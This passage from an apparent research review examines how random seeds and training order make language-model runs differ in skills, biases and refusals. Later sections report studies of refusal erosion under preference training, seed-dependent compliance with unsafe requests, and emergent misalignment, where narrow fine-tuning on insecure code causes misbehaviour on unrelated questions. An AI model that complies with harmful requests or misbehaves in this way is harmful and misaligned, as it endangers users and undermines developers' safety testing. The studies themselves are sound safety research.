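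A barrier between two networks shows that they have reached different solutions, but not that they have different skills. Two networks whose internal units do the same jobs in a different order would also have a barrier between them. The word-ambiguity runs suggest that such differences in arrangement can be common.

It is also unclear whether a run's early steps determine its later skills. Some of the Pythia runs learned the repetition task late in training. The first few thousand steps might have determined when they learned it, or random variation in later batches might have continued to affect the timing. One could test this by copying a run at several points in training, changing the order of the remaining data in each copy, and checking whether the copies learn the skill at the same step.

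### Warning signs in the weights

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for early signs of trouble in their fifty Pythia runs. They calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as overall size and spread, and fed them to a hidden Markov model. This statistical model assigns each checkpoint to one of five states and estimates how runs move between them. The researchers call a run's path through the states its training map.

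Healthy runs moved through the states in order. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, the two runs with loss spikes, returned to an earlier state. Both entered the third state too early, long before their test scores fell, and never moved on to the fourth as the healthy runs did.

The researchers then tried to predict each run's final score, averaged over four tests, from the number of checkpoints it had spent in each state. At 410 million parameters, this explained 99% of the variation between runs, but nearly all of that variation came from the two bad runs. At 160 million parameters, it explained 3%. At the three smaller sizes, it explained between 41% and 75%, but with ten runs and four independent counts, a regression on random numbers would explain about 44% on average. Van der Wal and colleagues regard only the 410-million-parameter result as predictive.

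Maps fitted to smaller models, except those fitted to the smallest size, also identified the two bad runs at 410 million parameters. But the prediction wasn't reliable until a run had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. By then a developer has spent 84% of the computing budget, so the method would save little money.

A healthy training map also doesn't guarantee that a run has learned a particular skill. Seven of the 410-million-parameter runs got every copying prompt right. If Baherwani and colleagues number the runs in the same way, those seven include seed 4, one of the two unstable runs, but not seeds 2 and 8, whose training looked normal. The map detects a run that is breaking down, which is a different problem from failing to learn one skill.

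### Predicting the rule from familiar data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict something more specific, which of two rules a model would apply to unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string satisfied two rules and every invalid string broke both:

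- Counting: the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and at no point from left to right have more parentheses closed than opened.

The string "(())" satisfies both rules, while "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings like "())(".

The models had one, two or three layers and different training settings. Each combination had 15 runs, pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three data orders. Starting weights and data order had similar effects. With the other settings fixed, changing either one could shift accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 points.

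Some one-layer models used a third rule, classifying unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. This happened in 18 of the 30 models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and in none of those trained with it. The 18 can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

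To predict behaviour, the researchers examined where each head attended when the model read the end of a familiar string. They counted heads whose attention separated points where too many parentheses had closed from other points, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so its absence was a much weaker predictor than its presence.

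The 96% depends partly on how common the nesting rule was. Only 2% of the two-layer models leaned clearly toward counting, so a guess of "nesting" was already likely to be right. Li and colleagues report that the link also held within the two-layer and three-layer models separately, and that using attention improved the prediction beyond what the training settings alone gave.

Some of 79 models trained to form questions had an attention head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly applied the correct rule to unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the models that applied the rule had such a head.

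An attention head can predict that a model follows the nesting rule without helping it do so. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of predictive head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Models with the more common type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference. A developer who strengthened every head associated with the nesting rule to encourage it could therefore weaken it.

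The method requires many models with known behaviour, and researchers must know in advance which rules to look for. Li and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to larger models, where individual heads matter less. Researchers use it on models after training, so it can't help a developer decide to stop a run early. Someone who already knows the competing rules can usually write test questions for which the rules give different answers, and testing the model on those would be more reliable than reading its attention patterns.

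## Whether the differences shrink in larger models

Researchers have traced missed skills to an attention pattern or a competing rule only in models far smaller than the assistants people use, and larger models may not differ in the same way. One possibility is that larger models converge on the same solution, so the differences fade with size. The other is that larger models learn the old skills reliably but also become able to learn new ones, and chance determines which models learn a new skill when it first becomes learnable.

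### Why larger models should converge

Suppose that text follows some true probability distribution p, so that every context has correct odds for the next token. The expected loss of a model q then has two parts:

L(q) = H + KL(p ‖ q)

The loss is the sum of two terms. The first, H, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the extra loss that comes from the model's odds being wrong. Larger models trained on enough data have a lower loss, so their second term is smaller and their odds are closer to the true odds p. Two models that are both close to p must also be close to each other.

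Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much two models' predictions can differ. If each model's loss is ε nats per token above the lowest possible loss, then on average at most √(2ε) of the probability has to move to turn one model's next-token distribution into the other's. That is up to 45% of the probability for an extra loss of 0.1 nats, and up to 14% for 0.01 nats. Models that fitted the true distribution perfectly would make identical predictions.

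The limit applies only to the average over all text. A rare skill barely affects the average loss, so the average difference between two models can become tiny while they still differ completely on that skill.

### Measuring the distance between runs

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested whether runs do converge. They gave two models trained from different seeds the same context and compared their odds for the next token:

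KL(A ‖ B) = Σ_s P_A(s) · ln( P_A(s) / P_B(s) )

where s runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The sky was" model A gives "blue" 80% and "grey" 20%, while model B gives each of them 50%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19 nats. In the other direction it is 0.22. The researchers averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over contexts. A falling average means that the runs are becoming more alike.

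Earlier studies often compared models by the correlation between their predictions, which can mislead. Two untrained models make nearly identical predictions because both spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, but the correlation between those predictions is near zero because each model's small deviations from an even spread are random. The KL divergence between them is small, which correctly reflects their similarity.

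Fehlauer and colleagues used the Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues released, with models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used five of the ten seeds at each size to save compute, and measured the divergence on 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile.

### Four phases of training

The distance between runs did not simply shrink as training went on.

| Phase | Training steps | Distance between runs | What the models are doing |
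|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | Learning how common each word is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Starting to use context, each run in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 on | Falls slowly in larger models | Refining their use of context |

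The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of 5%, its overall frequency in text. If one later gives it 40% and the other 15%, both have improved, but they differ more than before.

Model size matters in the last phase, which covers nearly 99% of a Pythia run. Larger models reconverged faster, while the distance between the smallest models mostly levelled off, so they finished training about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be a certain size before it can learn a stable distribution.

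The last phase began as the models got better at using information from earlier in the text. Other researchers have linked that ability to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may also stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes happened at the same time.

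The result for the 410-million-parameter models may understate the convergence. Van der Wal and colleagues identified one of the five runs, seed 3, as unstable at that size. If Fehlauer and colleagues included it, it was in four of the ten pairs they compared.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when they measured how much probability the models gave to the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair. The 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues pretrained also moved apart and then slowly together, although the released checkpoints skip the first 20,000 steps. The early phases are also less certain because developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this may affect their results for those phases.

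More training of the same kind might not close the remaining gap. Kishino and colleagues found that late in training a Pythia model's predictions changed by only 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte over 1,000 steps, compared with the roughly 0.1 that separates two seeds at 410 million parameters. They also found that between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the KL divergence from the predictions at step 120,000 grew in proportion to the number of steps since then raised to a power c. For a random walk c would be 1, but it was 0.15 at 410 million parameters and 0.33 at 6.9 billion. With c = 0.15, the divergence after ten times as many steps is only 1.4 times as large.

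So the larger model moved somewhat more freely than the smaller one, which was nearly stuck in its own region. Kishino and colleagues had only one run at each size above 410 million parameters, so they could not check whether larger models were moving toward one another.

### Rare words and content words

Fehlauer and colleagues also calculated the distance separately for different kinds of token. Runs stayed fairly close on frequent tokens throughout the third phase, but moved far apart on infrequent ones. By the end of training, they differed more on infrequent tokens than before training. Runs differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as "the", "she" and "must".

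Function words are also frequent, so the two patterns could have been the same pattern. A regression that included both properties supported the main results.

These findings limit what we can infer about specific skills from the average divergence. Suppose 90% of tokens are easy, and a larger model halves the divergence between runs on them, from 0.2 to 0.1 nats. The average then falls from 0.28 to 0.19 even if the divergence on the other 10% stays at 1 nat.

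Runs are likely to keep differing in their knowledge of particular subjects, because facts, names and technical terms consist mostly of content words, many of them rare. But failing to predict a rare word doesn't always show a missing ability, since a model can fail to predict a surname without lacking any skill.

### Repeated runs in 2026

The grammar study *From Parallels to Divergence* found mostly small gaps between seeds. It tested action nominal constructions, which turn an event into a noun phrase, as when "John destroyed the city" becomes "John's destruction of the city". The study rewrote English sentences into 96 artificial languages with different word orders and markers, and trained three models of about 124 million parameters on each language.

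The seeds performed alike on rules the models had mastered. All three scored 100% on the order of subject and verb in sentences with an object, in all 96 languages. The models were only 75.2% accurate at marking the subject of certain embedded clauses. On that rule, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.177 on the study's learning score from 0 to 1, or about nine points of accuracy. The average gap was 0.141 for a rule about constructions that act as possessors, and those constructions made up only 0.24% of the action nominals in the training text. Rarity in the training text can't explain both gaps, because embedded clauses were common.

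Chance errors alone would produce part of this pattern. Each test had 100 pairs of sentences per language. If three models each had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, their best and worst scores would differ by up to about 7 points on average. At 99% accuracy, the gap would be less than 2 points. So most of the disagreement on half-learned rules could be scattered errors. The study used only one model size, so it didn't test whether the gaps shrink in larger models.

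*ReScraper* repeated runs only at 400 million parameters, where the standard deviation of its combined score was about 0.004. In single runs at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, its corpus beat the best rival by about 0.012. If scores vary as much at these sizes, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.006, half the size of the lead. If they vary more, the lead is weaker evidence. However, the corpus led at all three sizes, which is less likely to be luck than a lead at one size.

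In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the three seeds that showed a consistent average benefit from training first on artificial languages, but inconsistent effects on grammar, were models of 3 billion parameters. Longer single runs showed a similar pattern. The average benefit was positive in all 14 comparisons between models trained with and without the method, including four at 7 billion parameters. The effect on grammar ranged from −15.5 to +3.1 points at 3 billion parameters and from −1.1 to +1.8 at 7 billion.

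The 7B models had a lower learning rate and a shorter schedule, and the researchers trained only one model with the method and one without, so those last figures aren't strong evidence that noise shrinks with size. The swings at smaller sizes came mostly from questions about quantifiers and words like "any" and "ever", which depend more on meaning than on sentence structure. This contrast between meaning and structure resembles the one between content words and function words.

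### Skills that a larger model can only just learn

A skill that every run has at one size tells us little about a harder skill at the same size. Suppose that a model of N parameters learns skill k with probability

p_k(N) = 1 / ( 1 + (N_k / N)² )

where N_k is the size at which half of all runs learn it. The formula is only an illustration, but any curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 would make the same point.

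| Model size | Skill A (half succeed at 100 million) | Skill B (half succeed at 1 billion) | Skill C (half succeed at 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 300 million | 90% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 3 billion | 99.9% | 90% | 8% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

A researcher who tested skill A at every size would find that chance differences between runs disappear as models grow, but one who tested whichever skill half the runs had at each size would find that they persist. The second test matters more to a developer, who usually builds a larger model to get abilities that the smaller one lacked.

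The result is the same if each attention head learns the right pattern independently of the others. If each head has a 5% chance of learning a pattern, at least one head in a 64-head model learns it 96% of the time. If the pattern is harder and each head is ten times less likely to learn it, that falls to 27%.

Real models show some signs that differences between runs shrink with size on some tests but not on others. At 410 million parameters, all ten Pythia runs passed the simplest copying test, but only seven passed the version with several prompts. D'Amour and colleagues' larger image classifier varied less between runs than their smaller one on some kinds of corrupted picture and more on others.

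Chance could still matter less overall in larger models. Each increase in size might add few new skills, or the range of sizes at which a skill depends on chance might narrow. Longer training would also reduce the role of chance if most runs that lack a skill are only late to learn it, since a delay of 3,000 steps matters less in a longer run. But chance could also come to matter more, and broad benchmarks can't settle the question because most of their questions test skills that nearly every run has or nearly every run lacks.

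A direct test would train at least ten models at each of several sizes. For each size, it would use questions that about half the runs answer correctly, and measure whether a run that answers one question correctly is more likely to answer related ones correctly. If this tendency weakened as models grew, that would be good evidence that the differences shrink.

### Above 7 billion parameters

The largest models that any of these studies pretrained more than once are Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter models, which differed only in initialisation. They trained their 13-billion-parameter model only once. A developer may have repeated a larger run, but none of the studies of random seeds described here includes one, so their conclusions about larger models are extrapolations.

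Computing time is the main obstacle to testing this in larger models. Training the 3-billion-parameter model in the artificial-language study on 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 hours of GPU time on Nvidia A100 chips. If computing time rises in proportion to both parameters and tokens, one run like Madaan and colleagues' would take about 26,000 hours on the same chips. One run of a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 13 million hours, and ten runs would take about 130 million.

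## Which differences survive into the finished model

Few people use a base model directly. Developers first post-train it to follow instructions, answer in a useful form and refuse harmful requests. Post-training could remove differences that arose by chance in the base model. It could also add new ones, because it involves random choices too.

### Checkpoints of a single run

Developers usually post-train the last checkpoint of a run, but pretraining could just as well have stopped a few thousand steps earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much the Pythia models' answers were still changing by comparing each run's final answers with its answers at earlier checkpoints. They used Cohen's kappa, as they had when comparing seeds. Agreement rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until about step 10,000, and then climbed until the end of training.

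Agreement between different seeds was also about 0.5 at step 10,000, so a model at that step agreed with its own final version only about as often as with a model from another seed. Over the remaining 133,000 steps, each run settled on its own answers, but agreement between seeds did not rise. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, so not all of the late changes were improvements.

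Fine-tuned models can change much faster than their ordinary scores suggest. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT and several similar models ten times each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose smoothly during training and barely differed between seeds. On a difficult test of reasoning about numbers, the final scores of one model's ten runs differed by up to 10 points, and scores could also differ widely between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Across checkpoints, scores on the ordinary tests had correlations above 0.95 with each other but were poorly correlated with scores on the difficult tests. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best ordinary score would therefore learn little about how it handled numbers.

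Zhou and colleagues traced the swings to questions whose answers change together. If c_i is 1 when a run gets question i right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the variance of the score on n questions is

(1/n²) · [ Σ_i Var(c_i) + Σ_(i≠j) Cov(c_i, c_j) ]

The first sum is the same as in the earlier formula for independent errors, and the second is the extra variance from questions that runs tend to get right or wrong together. On the unstable tests, the second sum was much larger. It has so many terms that even weak correlations between questions can make it large. On a test of 1,000 questions that each run has a 50% chance of getting right, independent errors give a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If every pair of questions has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 5.2 points.

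### Branches that differ in their last 1% of data

Two checkpoints that behave alike can also respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model after it had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematical text, or discussions of harmful requests and how to handle them safely.

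All six then went through the same two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from example answers, including some refusals. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Lu and colleagues measured how much of its refusal behaviour each model lost in the second stage:

erosion = (refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning) − (refusal rate after DPO)

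After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal of harmful requests and general ability. DPO then lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three seeds, and the 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9. When they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web-text copy's refusal rate again fell further, by 16.9 points compared with 6.1 for the safety-text copy.

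The safety text protected refusal only when it came last in training. A copy trained on the safety text and then on another 500 million tokens of web text lost about as much refusal as copies that had never seen the safety text. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests than the web-text copy and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability.

These copies differed because Lu and colleagues gave them different text, so the experiment doesn't show what a random seed does. In an ordinary run, the last 1% of the data is a random sample of the whole training set, and it would differ much less between runs. The effect also faded as earlier training got longer. The same 500 million tokens protected 9.1 points of refusal at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. For a model with a full-length pretraining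 run, the last few hundred million tokens probably matter little. But the results do show that two models that test equal after supervised fine-tuning may not be equal after the next stage.

### Which requests 150 models refuse

Testing whether differences between complete pretraining runs survive post-training requires several runs on the same data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) released such runs for models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes (different selections and mixtures of mostly web text) with three seeds for each. For some recipes, the standard deviation in accuracy between the 1-billion-parameter runs reached 2 percentage points on most tests.

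Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took the 75 largest base models and gave each the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 finished models. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful requests and used a classifier to mark which responses were refusals. They then calculated the correlation between every two models' refusal rates across the requests. A high correlation means that the two models tend to refuse the same requests.

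The refusal rates of two finished models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average fell to 0.811 for models from two runs on the same data, and to 0.779 for models trained on different data. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the pretraining run rather than the data. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes. One model's refusal rates account for about 97% of the variation in another's if both come from the same run, but only about 66% if they come from separate runs on the same data.

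Those figures include a correction for sampling noise. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses a request. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 11 points, so even two identical models would not have a correlation of 1. Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability by splitting its responses into two sets of ten and correlating the refusal rates from the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 responses is

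ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

r_corrected = r_observed / √( ρ_a · ρ_b )

For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, each has a reliability of about 0.95, and an observed correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81. The correction raises all three averages, so it doesn't create the gap between them. It mainly shows that two models from the same pretraining run are almost identical in what they refuse.

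Any two models will agree to some extent, because some requests are easier to recognise as harmful than others. This is probably why even models trained on different data reach a correlation of 0.779. The differences between runs are smaller in practice than the correlations may suggest. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of requests that one model refused least often and checked how often another model answered them. They chose the requests using half of the first model's responses and scored that model on the other half, so that chance would not inflate its score. A second model from the same run answered those requests 99.4% as often as the first, and a model from another run on the same data answered them 93.1% as often.

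The difference is clearer for single requests. When one model answered a request at least nine times in ten, another model from the same run also did so in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model from a different run on the same data. The researchers could also identify a model's pretraining run from its pattern of refusals. Given one finished model, they picked out the other model from the same run among all 75 runs every time, and 98% of the time when they used only a random 50 of the requests. They could identify the data recipe of an unfamiliar run only 48% of the time.

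Safety training left the differences between pretraining runs in place. Every model learned to refuse from the same examples, but how it treated other requests depended largely on its pretraining run.

### How often a model refuses

The data recipe affects how often a model refuses much more than which requests it refuses. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in overall refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain because there were only three runs per recipe, and the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

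The post-training seed can change the overall refusal rate while hardly changing the pattern of refusals across requests, because uniform shifts don't affect a correlation. If one model refuses every request 5 percentage points more often than another, the correlation between their refusal rates is still 1.

A developer who trains one model on each of two datasets to learn which makes for a safer model could be misled. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order from their recipes' six-model averages. A single model's refusal rate was typically 3.4 points away from its recipe's average, while the standard deviation across recipes was only 3.5 points. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the error to 2.0 points.

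The classifier that marked the responses often missed refusals. It labelled 52.8% of the requests as answered, but Chang and colleagues checked its labels and estimate that the true figure is about 28%. If the classifier repeated an error on near-identical responses, two models from one run could look more alike than they are. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The correlation was still higher within a run than between runs, by 0.156 on their labels and 0.203 on the classifier's, although the interval for the first figure is wide (0.036 to 0.294).

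The gap between runs was also present in smaller models, and when the researchers used different safety data.

| Models | Correlation, same pretraining run | Correlation, two runs on the same data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 data recipes, 1 billion parameters | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.173 |
| Main data recipe, 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |
| Main data recipe, 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
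| Main data recipe, 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |

The gap is a little smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million or 300 million, which fits the idea that runs become more alike as models grow. But the gap did not shrink between 150 million and 300 million, and three sizes and one data recipe are too little evidence to establish a trend.

Cost prevented a test on larger models. According to Chang and colleagues, each of the 7-billion-parameter runs that Madaan's team trained took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip, compared with the 26,000 estimated above. The post-training was also simpler than that of many current assistants. The researchers stopped before the reinforcement learning stages of the procedure they were following, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest those stages could change refusals again.

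### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues also checked whether the seed itself determines what a model refuses. They pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, but on their own hardware. The original and both reruns then received the same safety training.

Models trained with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, against 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models from one run. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between separate runs and a single run. The two new runs, which used the same hardware and software, had a correlation of 0.851 with each other, so moving to different machines was not the main cause of the remaining differences. The remaining explanation is hardware nondeterminism, the GPU rounding differences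 that vary from run to run.

In a related test, the researchers trained one model that shared only its starting weights with the original and another that shared only its data order. Neither factor made a detectable difference, as the correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for comparable pairs that shared neither. So for refusals too, a disturbance as small as Summers and Dinneen's single-weight change seems to be enough to produce nearly the full variation between runs.

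A developer therefore can't reproduce a model's exact behaviour by retraining it with the same seed and data. Only the saved weights preserve it. A safety test of one model is also only partial evidence about a retrained version, even one trained with the same settings. However, the reruns all came from one base model, so we don't know how much the figure of 0.844 would vary with a different one.

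### Biases and misbehaviour that follow the base model

Refusing is one of several behaviours that seem to depend more on the base model than on post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people make too. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer toward it. They asked each question with and without the misleading element and converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

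Researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that developers had used to fine-tune each one. They fine-tuned both models on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination, and called the method cross-tuning. If biases came from the instruction data, models that shared the data should have had similar bias scores.

Instead the models grouped mainly by base model. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance to others in its own group with its distance to those in the other group:

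s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance within the group and b is the average distance to the other group. The score was 0.104 for models grouped by base model and 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data. One test measures whether a model wrongly judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On this test, OLMo's original fine-tuned version had a bias of −0.32 and T5's had a bias of 0.50. After the swap, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones.

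A silhouette score can be as high as 1, so 0.104 means that the groups overlapped a good deal. The results show that this kind of fine-tuning didn't erase a base model's tendencies, but they can't show how much of those tendencies came from chance, because the two base models also differ in design, size and training data. The 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues pretrained are better evidence on that point, because only the seed differed. Even then, it can be hard to tell real differences from unreliable tests. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large variation between seeds on tests of gender bias, and suspect that the tests are too small or too poorly made to measure that bias.

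Researchers have found a similar link to the base model in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. It also reports that, across different learning schedules, no strong runs behaved better at the same or lower training loss, so varying the path of the fine-tuning did little to change the outcome for these models.

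Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models of 8 to 671 billion parameters with several seeds each, and only two showed emergent misalignment consistently. Larger models were more susceptible. If the effect varies with the seed in the other ten, a developer who fine-tuned one of them and saw no misbehaviour would have learned little about a second run. Some of those models may not show the effect at all.

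### What post-training adds

The fine-tuning seed can also affect a model's safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more of these requests in every pairing, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

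If errors on the 440 requests were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 2 points, and the best and worst of five runs would typically be about 4.6 points apart. The 9-point gap is wider, but it was the widest of many, because the researchers tested each combination after each of five passes through the data. Some of the gap also came from randomness in the responses, since Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different scores even when they tested the same model five times.

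*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and variation between runs was about twice the sampling error. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions fell to 35.6 from about 55. Similarly, some of the Qwen copies that Zhao and colleagues trained failed to relearn an answer format. Other behaviour was stable across the three Greek runs. All three reasoned in Greek, with a median reasoning length of 132 to 152 words.

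Three runs are too few to establish how often such a failure happens, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 4.4 points is 2.3 to 27.7. But the researchers had drawn five conclusions from differences smaller than the gap between seeds, and had to withdraw them. At that level of noise, they calculate they would need about 11 seeds per method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2.

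Post-training seeds may change the size of a side effect without changing its direction. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), fine-tuning a model to change its style of answering also raised its share of stereotyped answers, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points with three seeds. Only the first increase was clearly distinguishable from zero.

These results resemble those of the BERT experiments, where most of the variation on HANS came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They seem to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that two post-trained copies of one model refuse nearly the same requests. The studies may disagree because they changed different things. Chang and colleagues' post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, while each copy of BERT also got a new, randomly initialised classifier. Fraser's team and the Greek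 project used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, some of which start with random values. Juneja and colleagues found that the groups among their BERT models mostly disappeared when they trained the classifier first, which suggests that the random starting weights matter.

Another possible reason is how thoroughly the base model was trained. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that fine-tuning gives varied results when pretraining stops far from the point where the loss would level off. By this argument, one set of features stands out as useful in a more fully trained model, so every fine-tuning run relies on it. The post cites the contrast Juneja and colleagues found between BERT and RoBERTa, which had longer pretraining. Chang and colleagues' base models had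 trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio the Chinchilla work recommends, so their close agreement after post-training fits the argument. But the post calls its argument speculative, and no one has tested it by post-training early and late checkpoints of the same modern run with many seeds.

The evidence on finished models is also more about tendencies, such as refusing a request or showing a bias, than about abilities. A base model that lacks a skill might learn it in post-training if the examples require it, and would probably still lack it otherwise. Researchers could check this with little compute using the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, three of which failed some of Baherwani and colleagues' copying prompts. They could give all ten the same post-training, once with examples of copying and once without, and see whether the same three still failed.

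## What a scaling fit can say about one particular model

Developers have to decide how large a model to train, and what to prepare for, before the model exists. They usually rely on a scaling fit, which estimates the average result of all the runs they could make at a given size, though they will make only one. Kim and colleagues' runs typically ended about 0.009 nats apart in loss, so a good estimate of the average loss is also a good estimate for any one run. But when some runs learn a skill and others miss it, the average may not describe any of them.

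### The average run and the next run

Let m be the true average score of all possible runs at some size, and f the score that a scaling fit predicts. If the developer trains one model of that size, the expected squared error of the prediction is

(f − m)² + V

where V is the variance of the scores between runs. Training more small models, or choosing a better formula for the curve, can bring f closer to m. Neither changes V, so even a perfect curve typically misses the next run by about √V.

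When runs either succeed or fail, as in the mixture described earlier, the variance is

V = p(1 − p)(μ_S − μ_F)² + pσ_S² + (1 − p)σ_F²

Here p is the success probability, μ_S and μ_F are the two groups' average scores, and σ_S and σ_F are the standard deviations within each group. The first term comes from the gap between the groups and is usually by far the largest. With p = 0.5, successes at 0.90 and failures at 0.05, the mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A standard deviation of 0.03 within each group would raise the overall standard deviation by only 0.001. Every run scores roughly 0.4 above or below the mean.

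A curve that passes exactly through 0.475 therefore predicts the average correctly but is wrong about every model. A developer could not detect this from the curve, because a recipe whose runs all scored 0.475 would have the same mean. The useful forecast here is an even chance of scoring 0.90 or 0.05. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a forecast for a larger size needs both the probability of success and the score of a successful run.

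The problem remains even when success is nearly certain. At p = 0.95 the mean score is 0.86 and the standard deviation is still 0.19. On average, nineteen runs in twenty score slightly above the prediction, and the other scores 0.05.

### Why averages over many skills stay predictable

A broad benchmark tests many skills, and a run that is unlucky on one may be lucky on another. If a score averages K skills, each with variance V, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ across runs, then

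variance of the average = V · [ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · ρ ]

For 100 independent skills like the one above, the standard deviation of the average is 0.43/√100, or about 0.04. About 95% of runs would have averages between 0.39 and 0.56, so a developer could predict a run's average quite well without knowing which of the 100 skills the model would have.

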